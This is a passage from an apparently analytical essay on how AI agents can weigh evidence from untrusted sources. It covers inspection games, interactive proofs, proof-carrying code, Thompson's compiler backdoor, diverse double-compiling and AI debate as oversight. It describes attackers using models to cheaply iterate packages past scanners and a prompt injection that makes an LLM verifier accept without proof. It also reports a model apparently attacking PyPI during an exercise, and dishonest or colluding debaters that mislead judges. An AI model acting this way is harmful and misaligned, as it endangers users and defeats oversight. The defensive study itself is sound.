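The required evidence depends heavily on the possible loss. If a malicious package could cost only $200, the threshold would be 9%, and the agent could install the package without a scan. If it could cost $2 million, the threshold would be 0.001%, and a "safe" result would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, so even a scanner known to be honest wouldn't be enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that moving from everyday reliability to the level achieved in aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

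### When the stakes attract the attack

Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that Pauker and Kassirer's model assumes that probabilities and outcomes are independent. They discuss a medical exception, in which doctors define a disease by the events that treatment is supposed to prevent. An adversary creates a different exception, because adversaries attack more when they have more to gain.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather. People don't change the chance of rain by going out, but drivers affect the chance of meeting a police patrol by speeding, because the police prefer to do something else when nobody speeds.

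Suppose each attempt costs the attacker *c*, succeeds with probability *s* and brings a gain *g* if it succeeds. The attack is worthwhile if

$$s\,g > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad g > \frac{c}{s}$$

where *c*/*s* is the average cost of one success. In the package example, the honest scanner passes 1% of altered versions. If a programmer's day costs $400 and produces one version, a version that passes costs $40,000 on average. If a model produces a version for $0.50, it costs $50. An attacker who gains the $20,000 that the company loses would give up in the first case and make 400 times the outlay in the second.

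Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) warn in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if an AI monitor correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. An attacker who can keep trying needs 100 attempts on average, so the monitor makes a successful attack 100 times as expensive but not 100 times as rare. If each attempt costs $400, any miss rate below 2% makes a $20,000 prize unprofitable. If each attempt costs $0.50, the miss rate has to be below 0.0025%.

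A good record on small decisions is weak evidence about large ones. Suppose the agent has installed 10,000 scanned packages on hobby projects without harm, and a successful attack on any of them would have gained the attacker $10. The 3/*n* rule puts the rate of harm below 0.03%, well under the threshold. But no attacker would have spent $50 on an attack to gain $10. If the agent now installs packages on a payment system where a break-in is worth $1 million, attackers have a reason to try. The safety margin shrinks because attacks become more likely and because the larger potential loss lowers the threshold.

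The attacker's gain can differ from the victim's loss. Someone who steals computing time may gain a little from each of thousands of companies that barely notice, while a vandal can destroy irreplaceable files for no profit. A company has to estimate both, and the gain should include what the attacker could make from other victims of the same package.

### How many inputs to check

Checking every input is expensive, but random checks can deter an attacker who has something to lose. Let *g* now be the attacker's net gain from an unchecked attack, and *d* what the attacker loses if caught, including the cost of the attempt. If a company checks a random share *x* of inputs and a check always catches an attack, the average return on an attack is (1 − *x*)*g* − *xd*. This is zero or less if

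$$x \ge \frac{g}{g+d}$$

With *g* = $100 and *d* = $900, the company needs to check 10% of inputs. With *d* = 0 it has to check every one, because an attacker who loses nothing by being caught will try whenever there is any chance of getting through. For anonymous package authors, *d* is close to 0, since punishing them requires knowing who they are. If a failed attempt costs such an author $0.50, the company has to check 99.5% of packages.

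Checks can also miss attacks. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives a general result for checks that catch a violator with probability *λ*, where the required share becomes *g*/(*λ*(*g* + *d*)). With the figures above and checks that catch half of all attacks, the company has to check 20% of inputs. If checks catch fewer than 10% of attacks, even checking everything doesn't deter anyone. When *d* is zero, checking everything fails to deter if the checks miss any attacks at all. The result excludes both cases by requiring that an inspected violator expects to lose.

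The company's own incentives determine how many attacks remain. Suppose a check costs *k* and prevents a loss of *L* if the input is an attack. If a share *y* of inputs are attacks, a check saves *yL* on average. When *y* is above *k*/*L*, the company wants to check everything, and attackers stop. When *y* is below *k*/*L*, checking looks like a waste of money, so the company stops and the attackers come back. In the only equilibrium,

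$$x^{*}=\frac{g}{g+d} \quad\text{and}\quad y^{*}=\frac{k}{L}$$

If a check costs $10 and prevents a $20,000 loss, 1 in 2,000 inputs is an attack. (A check that cost more than about $20 would be pointless here, because the agent could write the code itself for less.)

Tsebelis concludes that in this kind of game, heavier penalties change how often the authorities check but not how many violations occur. If the penalty *d* rises from $900 to $9,900, the company needs to check only 1% of inputs instead of 10%. It reduces its checking to match, so 1 in 2,000 inputs is still an attack. Cheaper checks do reduce attacks. At $1 a check, the rate falls to 1 in 20,000.

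Whether a heavier fine reduces violations depends on who receives it. In the version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector collects the fine, so raising it makes inspection more attractive and the violation rate falls, but a company that catches a malicious package rarely collects anything.

The equilibrium also assumes that attackers can't tell which inputs the company will check, that each side's payoffs are stable and known to the other, and that the attacker cares about being caught. Tsebelis argues that people can reach the same rates without perfect rationality, by switching to whatever worked better last time. But some attackers don't respond to penalties at all. Mythos 5 apparently took its attack on PyPI for part of an exercise, so the threat of a penalty would have had little effect on it.

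Finally, the equilibrium assumes that the company can't commit to checking in advance. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes inspectors who announce a strategy and bind themselves to it. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an inspector who commits to a random schedule can get the other side to obey the rules for as long as inspections remain. A software company could do this by programming its agents to check a random 11% of inputs and giving managers no way to turn the checks off during a quiet month. Attackers with the payoffs above would then have no reason to attack, and the attack rate would fall from 1 in 2,000 to zero.

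A limited budget weakens the effect, because an attacker who can count the inspections may wait until they run out. Suppose a company can afford one thorough audit across ten releases of a package, and a dishonest maintainer wants to slip malicious code into one of them. The maintainer would lose as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding. In von Stengel's solution for the case where one side's gain is the other's loss, the company audits the first release with probability 1/11, the second with probability 1/10 if it hasn't yet used the audit, and so on. The maintainer can still gain, on average, 82% of what success would bring. Five audits would reduce that to about 20%.

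### Losses that nobody can reverse

The reliance rule compares installing the package with declining it for good. Often the agent can also wait, and waiting is more valuable when the harm is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed this for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness area. If better information may arrive later, the irreversible choice has to be good enough to justify giving up the chance to use that information.

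Suppose the scanner has a 5% chance of being hostile, so installing the package now gains about $7 on average. Waiting a week would cost $5 in delay, but other users would expose 80% of malicious packages in that time. Waiting would then gain about $12 on average, so it is the better choice even though the package already meets the 0.1% threshold. An adversary can reduce this advantage by writing code that does nothing for a month, so the 80% estimate has to be for packages whose authors expect users to wait.

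The company also has to treat a loss that would bankrupt it differently from one it can absorb. Suppose it installs 1,000 packages, each with a 0.05% chance of being malicious. If every malicious package costs $20,000, the company saves about $20,000 of work and loses $10,000 on average, so it comes out ahead. But it has a 39% chance of installing at least one malicious package. If a single one would bankrupt it, *L* has to include everything the company would have earned afterwards, which lowers the threshold for each package.

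### Many copies of one model

Companies often run many agents on the same model. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 0.05% chance of accepting a malicious package, the chance that five or more accept one is below 1 in 5,000. If they all read the same package and respond identically, there is a 0.05% chance that all 1,000 accept it at once. The expected loss is $10,000 in both cases, so the reliance rule gives the same answer as long as 1,000 simultaneous losses are 1,000 times as bad as one.

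The failures may cost much more if they all happen in one company, because no clean machines would be left from which to restore the others. Suppose they cost $100 million instead of $20 million. The total benefit of installing the package on 1,000 machines is $20,000, so the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.02%. The scanner's verdict is then sufficient only if the chance that the scanner is hostile is below 0.9%, compared with 8.5% for a single agent. Adding a second agent to check the first may not help much if both run the same model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, similarly notes that redundant components in robots may share software, communication or power dependencies.

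Identical agents also make an attack more profitable. An attacker has no reason to spend $40,000 developing an attack that can win only one $20,000 prize. But if 1,000 targets run the same model, the expected gain is over $13 million at the 67.2% rate of repeat success that Jain and colleagues measured. If the targets run different models, the measured rate is 11.8% and the expected gain is still more than $2 million, so variety reduces the profit but doesn't eliminate it.

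No single company has much incentive to take this into account. Each bears only its own loss, but by choosing a popular model it increases what an attacker can gain by targeting everyone who uses that model. The model's developer can better estimate the total loss across users.

### Standards for accidents and standards for attackers

Engineers have long used standards that demand stronger evidence as the stakes rise. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades these systems mainly by how often they may fail. Its levels suit, for example, a chemical plant's shutdown system, which has to work when the pressure gets too high.

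Security standards usually define levels by how capable an attacker the system can resist. Governments use the Common Criteria to evaluate IT products this way, and IEC 62443 does the same for industrial control systems. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, proposes such levels for protecting the files that contain a trained model. Theft of those files also matters for reliance, because an attacker could practise attacks on a private copy.

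| Standard | Lowest level | Highest level | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Fails in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed | Fails in 0.001% to 0.01% | Calculated hardware failure rates, stricter development and testing methods at each level, and a more independent assessor |
| Common Criteria | Resists attackers with basic potential | Resists attackers with high potential | Attacks by an independent laboratory, using public information at the lowest level and design documents and source code at higher ones |
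| IEC 62443 | Prevents casual or accidental misuse | Resists skilled, highly motivated attackers with extensive resources | Required features for each level, such as multi-factor login from untrusted networks from the third of four levels |
| RAND | Probably stops amateurs | Probably stops top-priority operations by the most capable states | Security measures that experts judge sufficient for each level; in 2024 RAND thought the highest was not yet achievable |

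The two kinds of standard can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. If the scanner is honest and nobody selects packages to get past it, a "safe" result would justify installation even if the scanner missed up to 9.4% of malicious packages. Its actual miss rate of 1% is more than good enough by that measure, but would only put it at the better end of IEC 61508's lowest level.

Under the Common Criteria, evaluators would rate how hard it is to get a malicious package past the scanner. They give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs, and a product resists "basic" attackers only if every practical attack scores at least 10. A competent programmer needs more than three months to make 100 versions by hand, so the attack would score at least 16. A model cuts the time to less than a day and the score to at most 3. The scanner then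 wouldn't qualify for even the lowest level, although its code and miss rate haven't changed.

Certificates based on the attacker's means go out of date as AI reduces the time and skill an attack needs. They also leave customers to decide which attackers to expect. A failure-rate target avoids that question by assuming that the causes of failure don't react to the system. IEC 61508 accounts for this limit by calling for a separate analysis of security threats if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable.

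Neither kind of level means much without the conditions under which it holds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes six levels for robots and other physical AI systems, and ties each rating to a particular system, task, environment and set of evidence. For the scanner, the conditions would have to include whether package authors can see its verdicts.

### Does a strategic attack have a probability?

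The reliance rule requires a probability of harm, and some analysts deny that a meaningful one exists when the opponent is intelligent. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that attackers know things about their own plans that analysts don't, and can react to the analysis itself. If a government guards the targets it considers most likely, a terrorist who learns of this will choose another, and the estimate will no longer be accurate.

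Tsebelis supports part of this argument. He distinguishes the frequency of an event such as rain from the mix of moves an opponent chooses in order to be unpredictable. Everyone benefits from a better weather forecast, but an opponent will try to spoil any forecast of its own behaviour. He proposes calculating both sides' best strategies instead, as in the inspection game, but this requires knowing what the opponent wants.

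When a defender doesn't know that, it can choose the action whose worst-case loss is smallest. Cryptographers reason similarly when they design a system to withstand every attacker with a given amount of computing power, without asking how many there are. In the package example, the worst case is that the package is malicious and the scanner hostile. Installing the package could lose $20,000, while declining loses nothing compared with the agent writing the code itself, so the agent should decline whatever the scanner reports.

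Those who defend probabilities reply that every decision implies one. If the company cares only about average gains and losses, installing the package implies that it puts the chance of malice below 0.1%, and declining implies that it doesn't. Refusing to name a number only makes the assumption harder to examine. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argue that a player should treat an opponent's move like any other uncertain event, estimate its probability from whatever the player knows, and choose the action with the best expected result. On this view, the company should estimate the chance of malice from how many authors could profit from an attack and how easily they could capture the scanner, and install the package if that chance is below 0.1%.

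Strict worst-case reasoning also rules out too much. The compiler might contain a backdoor, and so might the coding agent's own model, so having the agent write the code itself isn't safe either. Defenders of the approach avoid this by assuming limits on what the attacker can do, for example that it can write packages but can't tamper with the compiler. Choosing those limits involves judging which attacks are likely.

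The argument that decisions imply probabilities has a weakness too. An implied probability describes the company's choice but isn't evidence that the choice was right. Someone who installs the package without thinking also acts as if the risk were below 0.1%.

A compromise is to use a range of probabilities. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) describes a decision-maker who considers several probabilities plausible and judges each action by its worst average result among them. Both this rule and a single best estimate favour installing the scanner if the company thinks its chance of being hostile is between 1% and 5%, and declining if the range is 10% to 30%. They can disagree only if the range includes the break-even probability of 8.5%. With a range of 1% to 20% and a best estimate of 5%, the single estimate favours installing, for an average gain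 of $7, while the worst-case rule favours declining, because installing would lose an average of $24 if the probability were 20%.

For most decisions about external inputs, it seems best to estimate the probability that a hostile source is present and assume the worst about what it would do. The 8.5% limit already does this. It uses a probability that the scanner is hostile and assumes that a hostile scanner always gives the most damaging verdict. Brown and Cox's objection still applies to the probability estimate. If the company announces that its agents install whatever this scanner approves, capturing the scanner becomes more valuable to an attacker, and an estimate of *q* made before the announcement is too low.

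## Checking a claim without trusting its source

The agent that received 83 and 97 from a competitor needed one multiplication to check that they are factors of 8,051. Finding them by dividing by each prime number in turn would have taken 23 divisions. This gap grows quickly with the size of the number. No published method would factor a 600-digit product of two large primes on existing computers in a lifetime, but a laptop can multiply the two primes in a fraction of a second.

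The competitor's motives make no difference to this check, because a wrong answer fails however the competitor arrived at it. This removes the limit of 1/*q* on the likelihood ratio of a claim from a source with a probability *q* of being hostile. If a check accepts true claims with probability *c* and false ones with probability at most *ε*, a claim that passes has a ratio of at least

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon}$$

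whatever *q* is. For a multiplication, *ε* is zero unless the computer makes an error.

Someone can prove that a package contains a malicious line by pointing to it, but many claims, such as the claim that a package is clean, can't be proved by pointing to anything. A verifier can still check some claims that something is absent by asking the source questions that it could answer correctly only if the claim were true.

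### Interactive proofs

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, study conversations between a prover, which may have unlimited computing power and may lie, and a verifier, which has limited time. A protocol for such a conversation is an interactive proof if it has two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it with probability close to 1.
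- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, whatever the prover does, except with a stated small probability.

One of their examples concerns square numbers in modular arithmetic. Working modulo 7 means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The squares of 1 to 6 then leave just three values, 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square modulo 7. Each round of the protocol goes as follows:

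1. The verifier secretly picks a random number from 1 to 6 and squares it modulo 7.
2. It secretly flips a coin. On heads it sends the prover the square, and on tails it sends 3 times the square, modulo 7.
3. The prover replies "heads" or "tails", and the verifier rejects the claim if the reply is wrong.

On heads the message is 1, 2 or 4, and on tails it is 3, 5 or 6, so an honest prover is always right. Now suppose a dishonest prover makes the same claim about 2, which is a square because 3 × 3 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. Doubling 1, 2 and 4 gives 2, 4 and 1. The messages are the same on heads and tails, and equally likely, so they carry no information about the coin. However capable the prover is, it can only guess, and its chance of surviving *n* rounds is

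$$2^{-n}$$

This is 1 in 1,024 for 10 rounds and about 1 in a million for 20.

A verifier could list the squares modulo 7 without help. Nobody knows a practical way to do the same modulo a 600-digit number whose factors are secret, but the protocol still works there, with the same chance of error per round.

A defender would need 3 million clean tests to support a failure rate of 1 in a million, and the result would cover only attacks like the ones tried. The verifier gets the same figure from 20 questions, and it holds for every possible prover, including kinds that nobody has thought of. The guarantee is stronger because the prover must commit to a claim before the verifier picks the questions at random. If the verifier asks 40 questions per attempt, a prover that tries a million times has only about a 1 in a million chance of ever succeeding.

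Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know its program, only to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses. If the coins leaked, a dishonest prover would pass every round of this protocol. The verifier must also be a program that only compares the reply with the coin. If the verifier were a language model that read free text from the prover, a prompt injection could make it accept without any proof.

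Later work showed that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, a very large class containing everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In practice, the difficulty is often with the prover, since even an honest one may need an impossible amount of computing to answer the questions.

### Software that comes with a proof

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applies the same asymmetry to software from strangers. The user publishes a safety policy, and the programmer has to supply a formal proof that the program obeys it. In the package example, the policy might forbid the package from opening network connections or touching files outside its own folder.

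The company's checker first derives a logical formula from the code. If the formula is true, the code is guaranteed to obey the policy. The checker then checks each step of the author's proof of this formula. Because the checker derives the formula itself, the author can't attach a valid proof about some other, harmless program. If somebody alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the code that arrives still obeys the policy. A program that passes can run without further monitoring.

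*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how the core of an operating system could use such proofs to accept programs from untrusted applications. Necula reports a trial with packet filters, which select the network traffic an application needs. Because the filters needed no checks while running, they were ten times faster than equivalents written in a common restricted language.

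Undetectable backdoors can survive any feasible amount of testing, but a proof covers everything the code could do, so it rules out any backdoor that would break the policy. Producing the proof is the hard part. Necula doubted that his method of proving finished programs safe would scale to programs of realistic size, and suggested that compilers should generate proofs as they translate the source code. The code's author has to produce the proof only once, and can use any tool, including an AI system that the company would never trust, because the check doesn't depend on where the proof came from.

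Some safe packages will come without a proof, and an agent that requires one will reject them. For the coding agent, rejecting a safe package costs $20, while accepting a malicious one costs $20,000, so soundness matters far more than completeness. Suppose only 1 in 10 safe packages came with a valid proof, and bugs in the checker let through 1 in 10,000 malicious packages. The likelihood ratio would be 1,000, compared with the 10.1 the agent needs, as long as every kind of malice the company cares about violates the policy.

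Mathematicians can use proof assistants, such as Lean, to check a proof without trusting its source. An author writes out every step in a formal language, and a fairly small program checks that each one follows from fixed rules. A mathematician could therefore accept a thousand-page proof from a hostile AI system without reading it, but would still need to read the statement it proves.

### What a valid proof leaves open

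Users of Necula's method still have to trust the program that does the checking and the logical rules behind the policy. Keeping both small makes them easier to inspect. Appel and Felty point out that earlier versions of proof-carrying code built rules about data types into the logic, so users had to accept them. They show how the code's author can instead prove these rules from more basic logic, which leaves users with less to take on trust.

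The specification can also be wrong. A policy that forbids network connections but lets a package write to a shared folder won't stop password theft if a backup program uploads that folder every night. A hostile author can read the published policy and look for such gaps.

A specification can be correct and still fail to capture its purpose. A package that calculates sales tax wrongly might obey every rule about file and network access. In mathematics, a formal statement about every even prime greater than 2 is easy to prove because there are no such numbers. An author who wanted to claim a famous result could hide an impossible condition like this in fifty pages of definitions. Dykstra notes that formal methods assume somebody can specify the important properties, and warns that plausible explanations from AI systems can take the place of evidence. A source's summary of what its proof establishes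 is one such explanation, and the proof checker doesn't verify it.

### Thompson's compiler

The checker is itself a compiled program. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how a compiler can corrupt programs whose source code is clean.

Ken Thompson changed a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added another change that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiled it. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result, and restored the original source. From then on, the installed compiler turned the clean compiler source into another corrupted compiler that still added the password, though the source of the compiler and the login program contained no trace of it.

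Thompson concludes, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He adds that he could have altered an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead, and that lower-level changes are harder to detect. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the possibility ten years earlier, in a security review of the Multics operating system.

### How far the regress can be cut

Thompson's attack works because a corrupted compiler produces all of its own successors. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, breaks this chain with an unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, somebody supposedly produced a compiler A by compiling its source code S with an earlier copy of A. The test has three steps:

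1. Compile S with an unrelated compiler T. The result, B, is made up of different machine instructions from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave as S prescribes.
2. Compile S again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A bit by bit.

If A has no hidden addition, A and C are both the output of compiling S with a compiler that behaves as S prescribes, so they are identical. If A has a hidden addition, C lacks it and the two differ. An attacker can avoid this only by corrupting T as well, so that it adds the same thing. That is hard because the defender picks T, possibly years after the attack, and could even write it. T can be slow, and can contain malicious code if that code doesn't affect the test.

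The method assumes that S defines a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and that the computers and comparison program used for the test are trustworthy. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under assumptions of this kind, using an automated prover and a separate program to recheck the proof. He also tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that somebody had deliberately corrupted.

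*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes how the developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a safe starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system, later used the technique. They got identical results on three versions of Linux with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three systems share so much software.

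In a mailing-list discussion also titled *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Evron, 2009), Gadi Evron objected that the problem of trust extends beyond the compiler, up and down the chain, until people take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that one can widen the definition of "compiler" to include other components and apply the test to them too. But comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files, and Wheeler's page mentions a processor that researchers sabotaged in 2016 in a way that a single employee at a chip factory could copy. The regress therefore doesn't end, but a defender can replace blind faith in one compiler with the weaker assumption that nobody has corrupted two unrelated ones in the same way.

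A match also shows only that A corresponds to its source code, S. If S contains a malicious line, A and C will still match, so somebody has to read S, although that is far easier than reading machine code.

### Signatures and provenance

Most packages come with a digital signature but no proof. A valid signature shows origin and integrity, because the holder of the author's secret key must have signed exactly these bytes. Signatures would have exposed the stranger's comment that coding agents mistook for a maintainer's if the maintainer had signed every comment and a conventional program had checked the signatures.

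A signature doesn't show that the signer is honest or right, or that nobody has stolen the key. Wheeler quotes the developers of the Qubes operating system, who warn that properly signed software may still contain a backdoor, because its developer could be malicious, under pressure or hacked. Necula similarly calls reliance on signatures weak, since even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

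In the package example, suppose the 5% chance that the scanner's verdict is hostile consists of a 3% chance that somebody altered it in transit and a 2% chance that the scanner is under hostile control. If the scanner signs its verdicts and the agent checks the signature, only the 2% remains, and the likelihood ratio of "safe" rises from 16 to 32. This is a useful gain, but a better signature scheme can't raise the ratio further.

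Provenance is evidence of where an input came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. For software, it can include a record of the source code, tools and computer used to produce a package. A 2015 attack described on Wheeler's page shows why the tools matter. Attackers persuaded iPhone app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools, which inserted malicious code into their apps. The security company FireEye reported more than 4,000 affected apps. Checking the developers' identities would not have exposed the attack, because they were genuine developers who meant no harm.

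A provenance record is itself a claim, but outsiders can sometimes check it. If a build is reproducible, anyone can recompile the published source code and compare the result with the distributed package. Wheeler recommends this check as a defense against attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, where intruders inserted a backdoor during the build.

### Debate between AI systems

Some claims are too large for anyone to check in full and too informal to prove by machine. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge has to examine only the points where they disagree.

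Suppose one system claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $1 million, and another disputes this. The judge asks the first system for the total of each half of the pile and checks that the two add up to $1 million. The challenger names the half whose total it considers wrong, and the first system splits that half again. After ten splits one invoice is left, and the judge reads it. If the original total was false, at least one half's total must be wrong at every split, so a competent challenger can trace the error to a single invoice. If the original total was true, an honest claimant never has to state a false subtotal. In either case, the judge reaches the right answer by doing ten additions and reading one invoice.

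The theoretical guarantee generalises this. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, a judge with limited time can use debate to answer any question in PSPACE, provided that both sides play optimally. But optimal play could require an impractical amount of computing. With later protocols, an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount, even if its opponent has exponentially more. A dishonest debater can also break its case into so many obscure steps that an honest opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. Researchers have proposed a protocol to reduce this risk.

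*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a simplified form of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One model proposes a solution, a critic (a copy of the same model) agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The table shows how much better the judge did than under "consultancy", where it hears only the proposer. The measure gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

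| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |

The two small differences could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as something to verify. In the two pairings with no gain, judges did much less of their own checking after receiving a critique and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, and a single critique worked as well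 as several rounds of argument. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. No model in the study had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so the results don't show how the judges would handle deliberate deception.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with one copy assigned a false position. They asked people which of two statements was true, and the share who were right rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When people heard from only one AI system, the share barely changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate therefore helped, but more than four in ten people still chose the false statement. People who answered a related question on the same topic also did better after a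 debate, at 58.4% compared with 50.6%, but chance could easily explain that difference.

The results for AI judges, which matter more to an agent, were mixed. When the researchers didn't give the judges a prior opinion, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance. In panels of identical AI judges, a minority switched to the majority's answer more often when the minority was right than when it was wrong.

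An agent that reads one source's case for its own product is in a situation closer to consultancy than to debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many human errors in earlier consultancy experiments to the AI system obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent with an interest in revealing that evidence should make obscuring it less effective.

### When both sides mislead the judge

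Debate's guarantee fails if neither side tries to expose the truth. In the invoice example, a challenger that works for the claimant can keep pointing to the half that is correct. The judge will then read a genuine invoice and accept a false total. If the package's author controls both the system defending the package and the one criticising it, an argument between them is no better evidence than a single verdict of "safe".

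Even a sincere opponent can lose if the judge has predictable weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They also cite an experiment in which training debaters against a weaker judge improved the judge's accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit it. Another recent experiment found that training with debate reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method. It is unclear which effect would be stronger with more capable debaters.

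*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that adversarial persuasion demands too much of the judge. It proposes that the two systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a simple point that the judge can verify, and reports that this raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. But cooperation would be risky if either system were hostile, because the systems decide which point the judge sees.

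Both approaches work best when they end in something the judge can check without relying on either side, such as an invoice or an input that makes a program crash. An agent that uses debate should therefore give little weight to which side argues better. It should choose its own critic and reward the critic only for defects that a test or proof confirms.

### Claims that resist checking

Some claims can't be checked when the agent has to decide. Suppose a source gives a 90% chance that a package's maintainer will still be supporting it in a year. Even if the maintainer quits next month, the forecast may still have been reasonable. The agent could check whether about 90 of a hundred such forecasts came true, but a hostile source can build up a good record so that a later lie is believed.

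No calculation can verify testimony about events that nobody else observed. If an author says that no one else has ever had access to the signing key, the agent can only look for traces that a break-in would have left, such as a log entry, and whoever stole the key may also have edited the log.

It may be unclear what would make a value judgement false. A sound check rejects false claims, so soundness has no definite meaning for a claim like "this licence is fair" until somebody says what counts as fair. The agent can check what the licence forbids, but its principal has to decide how much that matters. Debate might help with such questions, but Elasky and colleagues say it is still untested whether their results carry over to subjects where no program can verify the answer.

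When an agent can't check a claim, the best option is often to replace it with one it can check. Nobody can prove to the coding agent that the package's author means well, but the author may be able to prove that the package never opens a network connection.

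## Agreement, identity and reputation among many sources

An agent that can't check a claim can ask several sources about it. In the package example, an honest scanner labels 1% of malicious packages safe. If three honest scanners make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss a malicious package is

$$0.01^3 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million. Three "safe" verdicts then have a likelihood ratio of about 857,000, compared with 95 for one. In exchange, 14% of safe packages get at least one "unsafe" verdict.

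### Shared mistakes and shared owners

Multiplying the three rates is correct only if the scanners' misses are independent. Suppose half of each scanner's misses come from a trick that none of the three recognises, because their makers trained them on the same samples. Then 0.5% of malicious packages pass all three scanners, 5,000 times as many as before, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 171.

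A shared owner weakens the evidence from agreement even more. Suppose each scanner has a 5% chance of being hostile, and a hostile scanner always says "safe". If the three are hostile or honest independently of each other, three "safe" verdicts have a ratio of about 4,100. If one firm secretly runs all three, so all are hostile or all are honest, the ratio is 17, barely more than the 16 for a single scanner, because the limit of 1/*q*, here 20, applies to the whole group. A package that could cost the company $2 million requires a ratio of about 1,000, so only the independent scanners would provide enough evidence.

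Independent misses also give less protection against an author who can test versions against the scanners first. At $0.50 a version, an author who relied on chance to get past all three scanners at once would spend $500,000 on average. But if the author can find a change that gets past each scanner separately, then combine the three changes in one package, that takes only about 300 versions and costs about $150.

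### How often AI models make the same mistake

Models from different companies share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. Paying for both to get a second opinion would have added almost nothing.

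Voting doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

For numerical estimates, a formula shows how much shared error costs. If *n* sources have errors of the same size, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of

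$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

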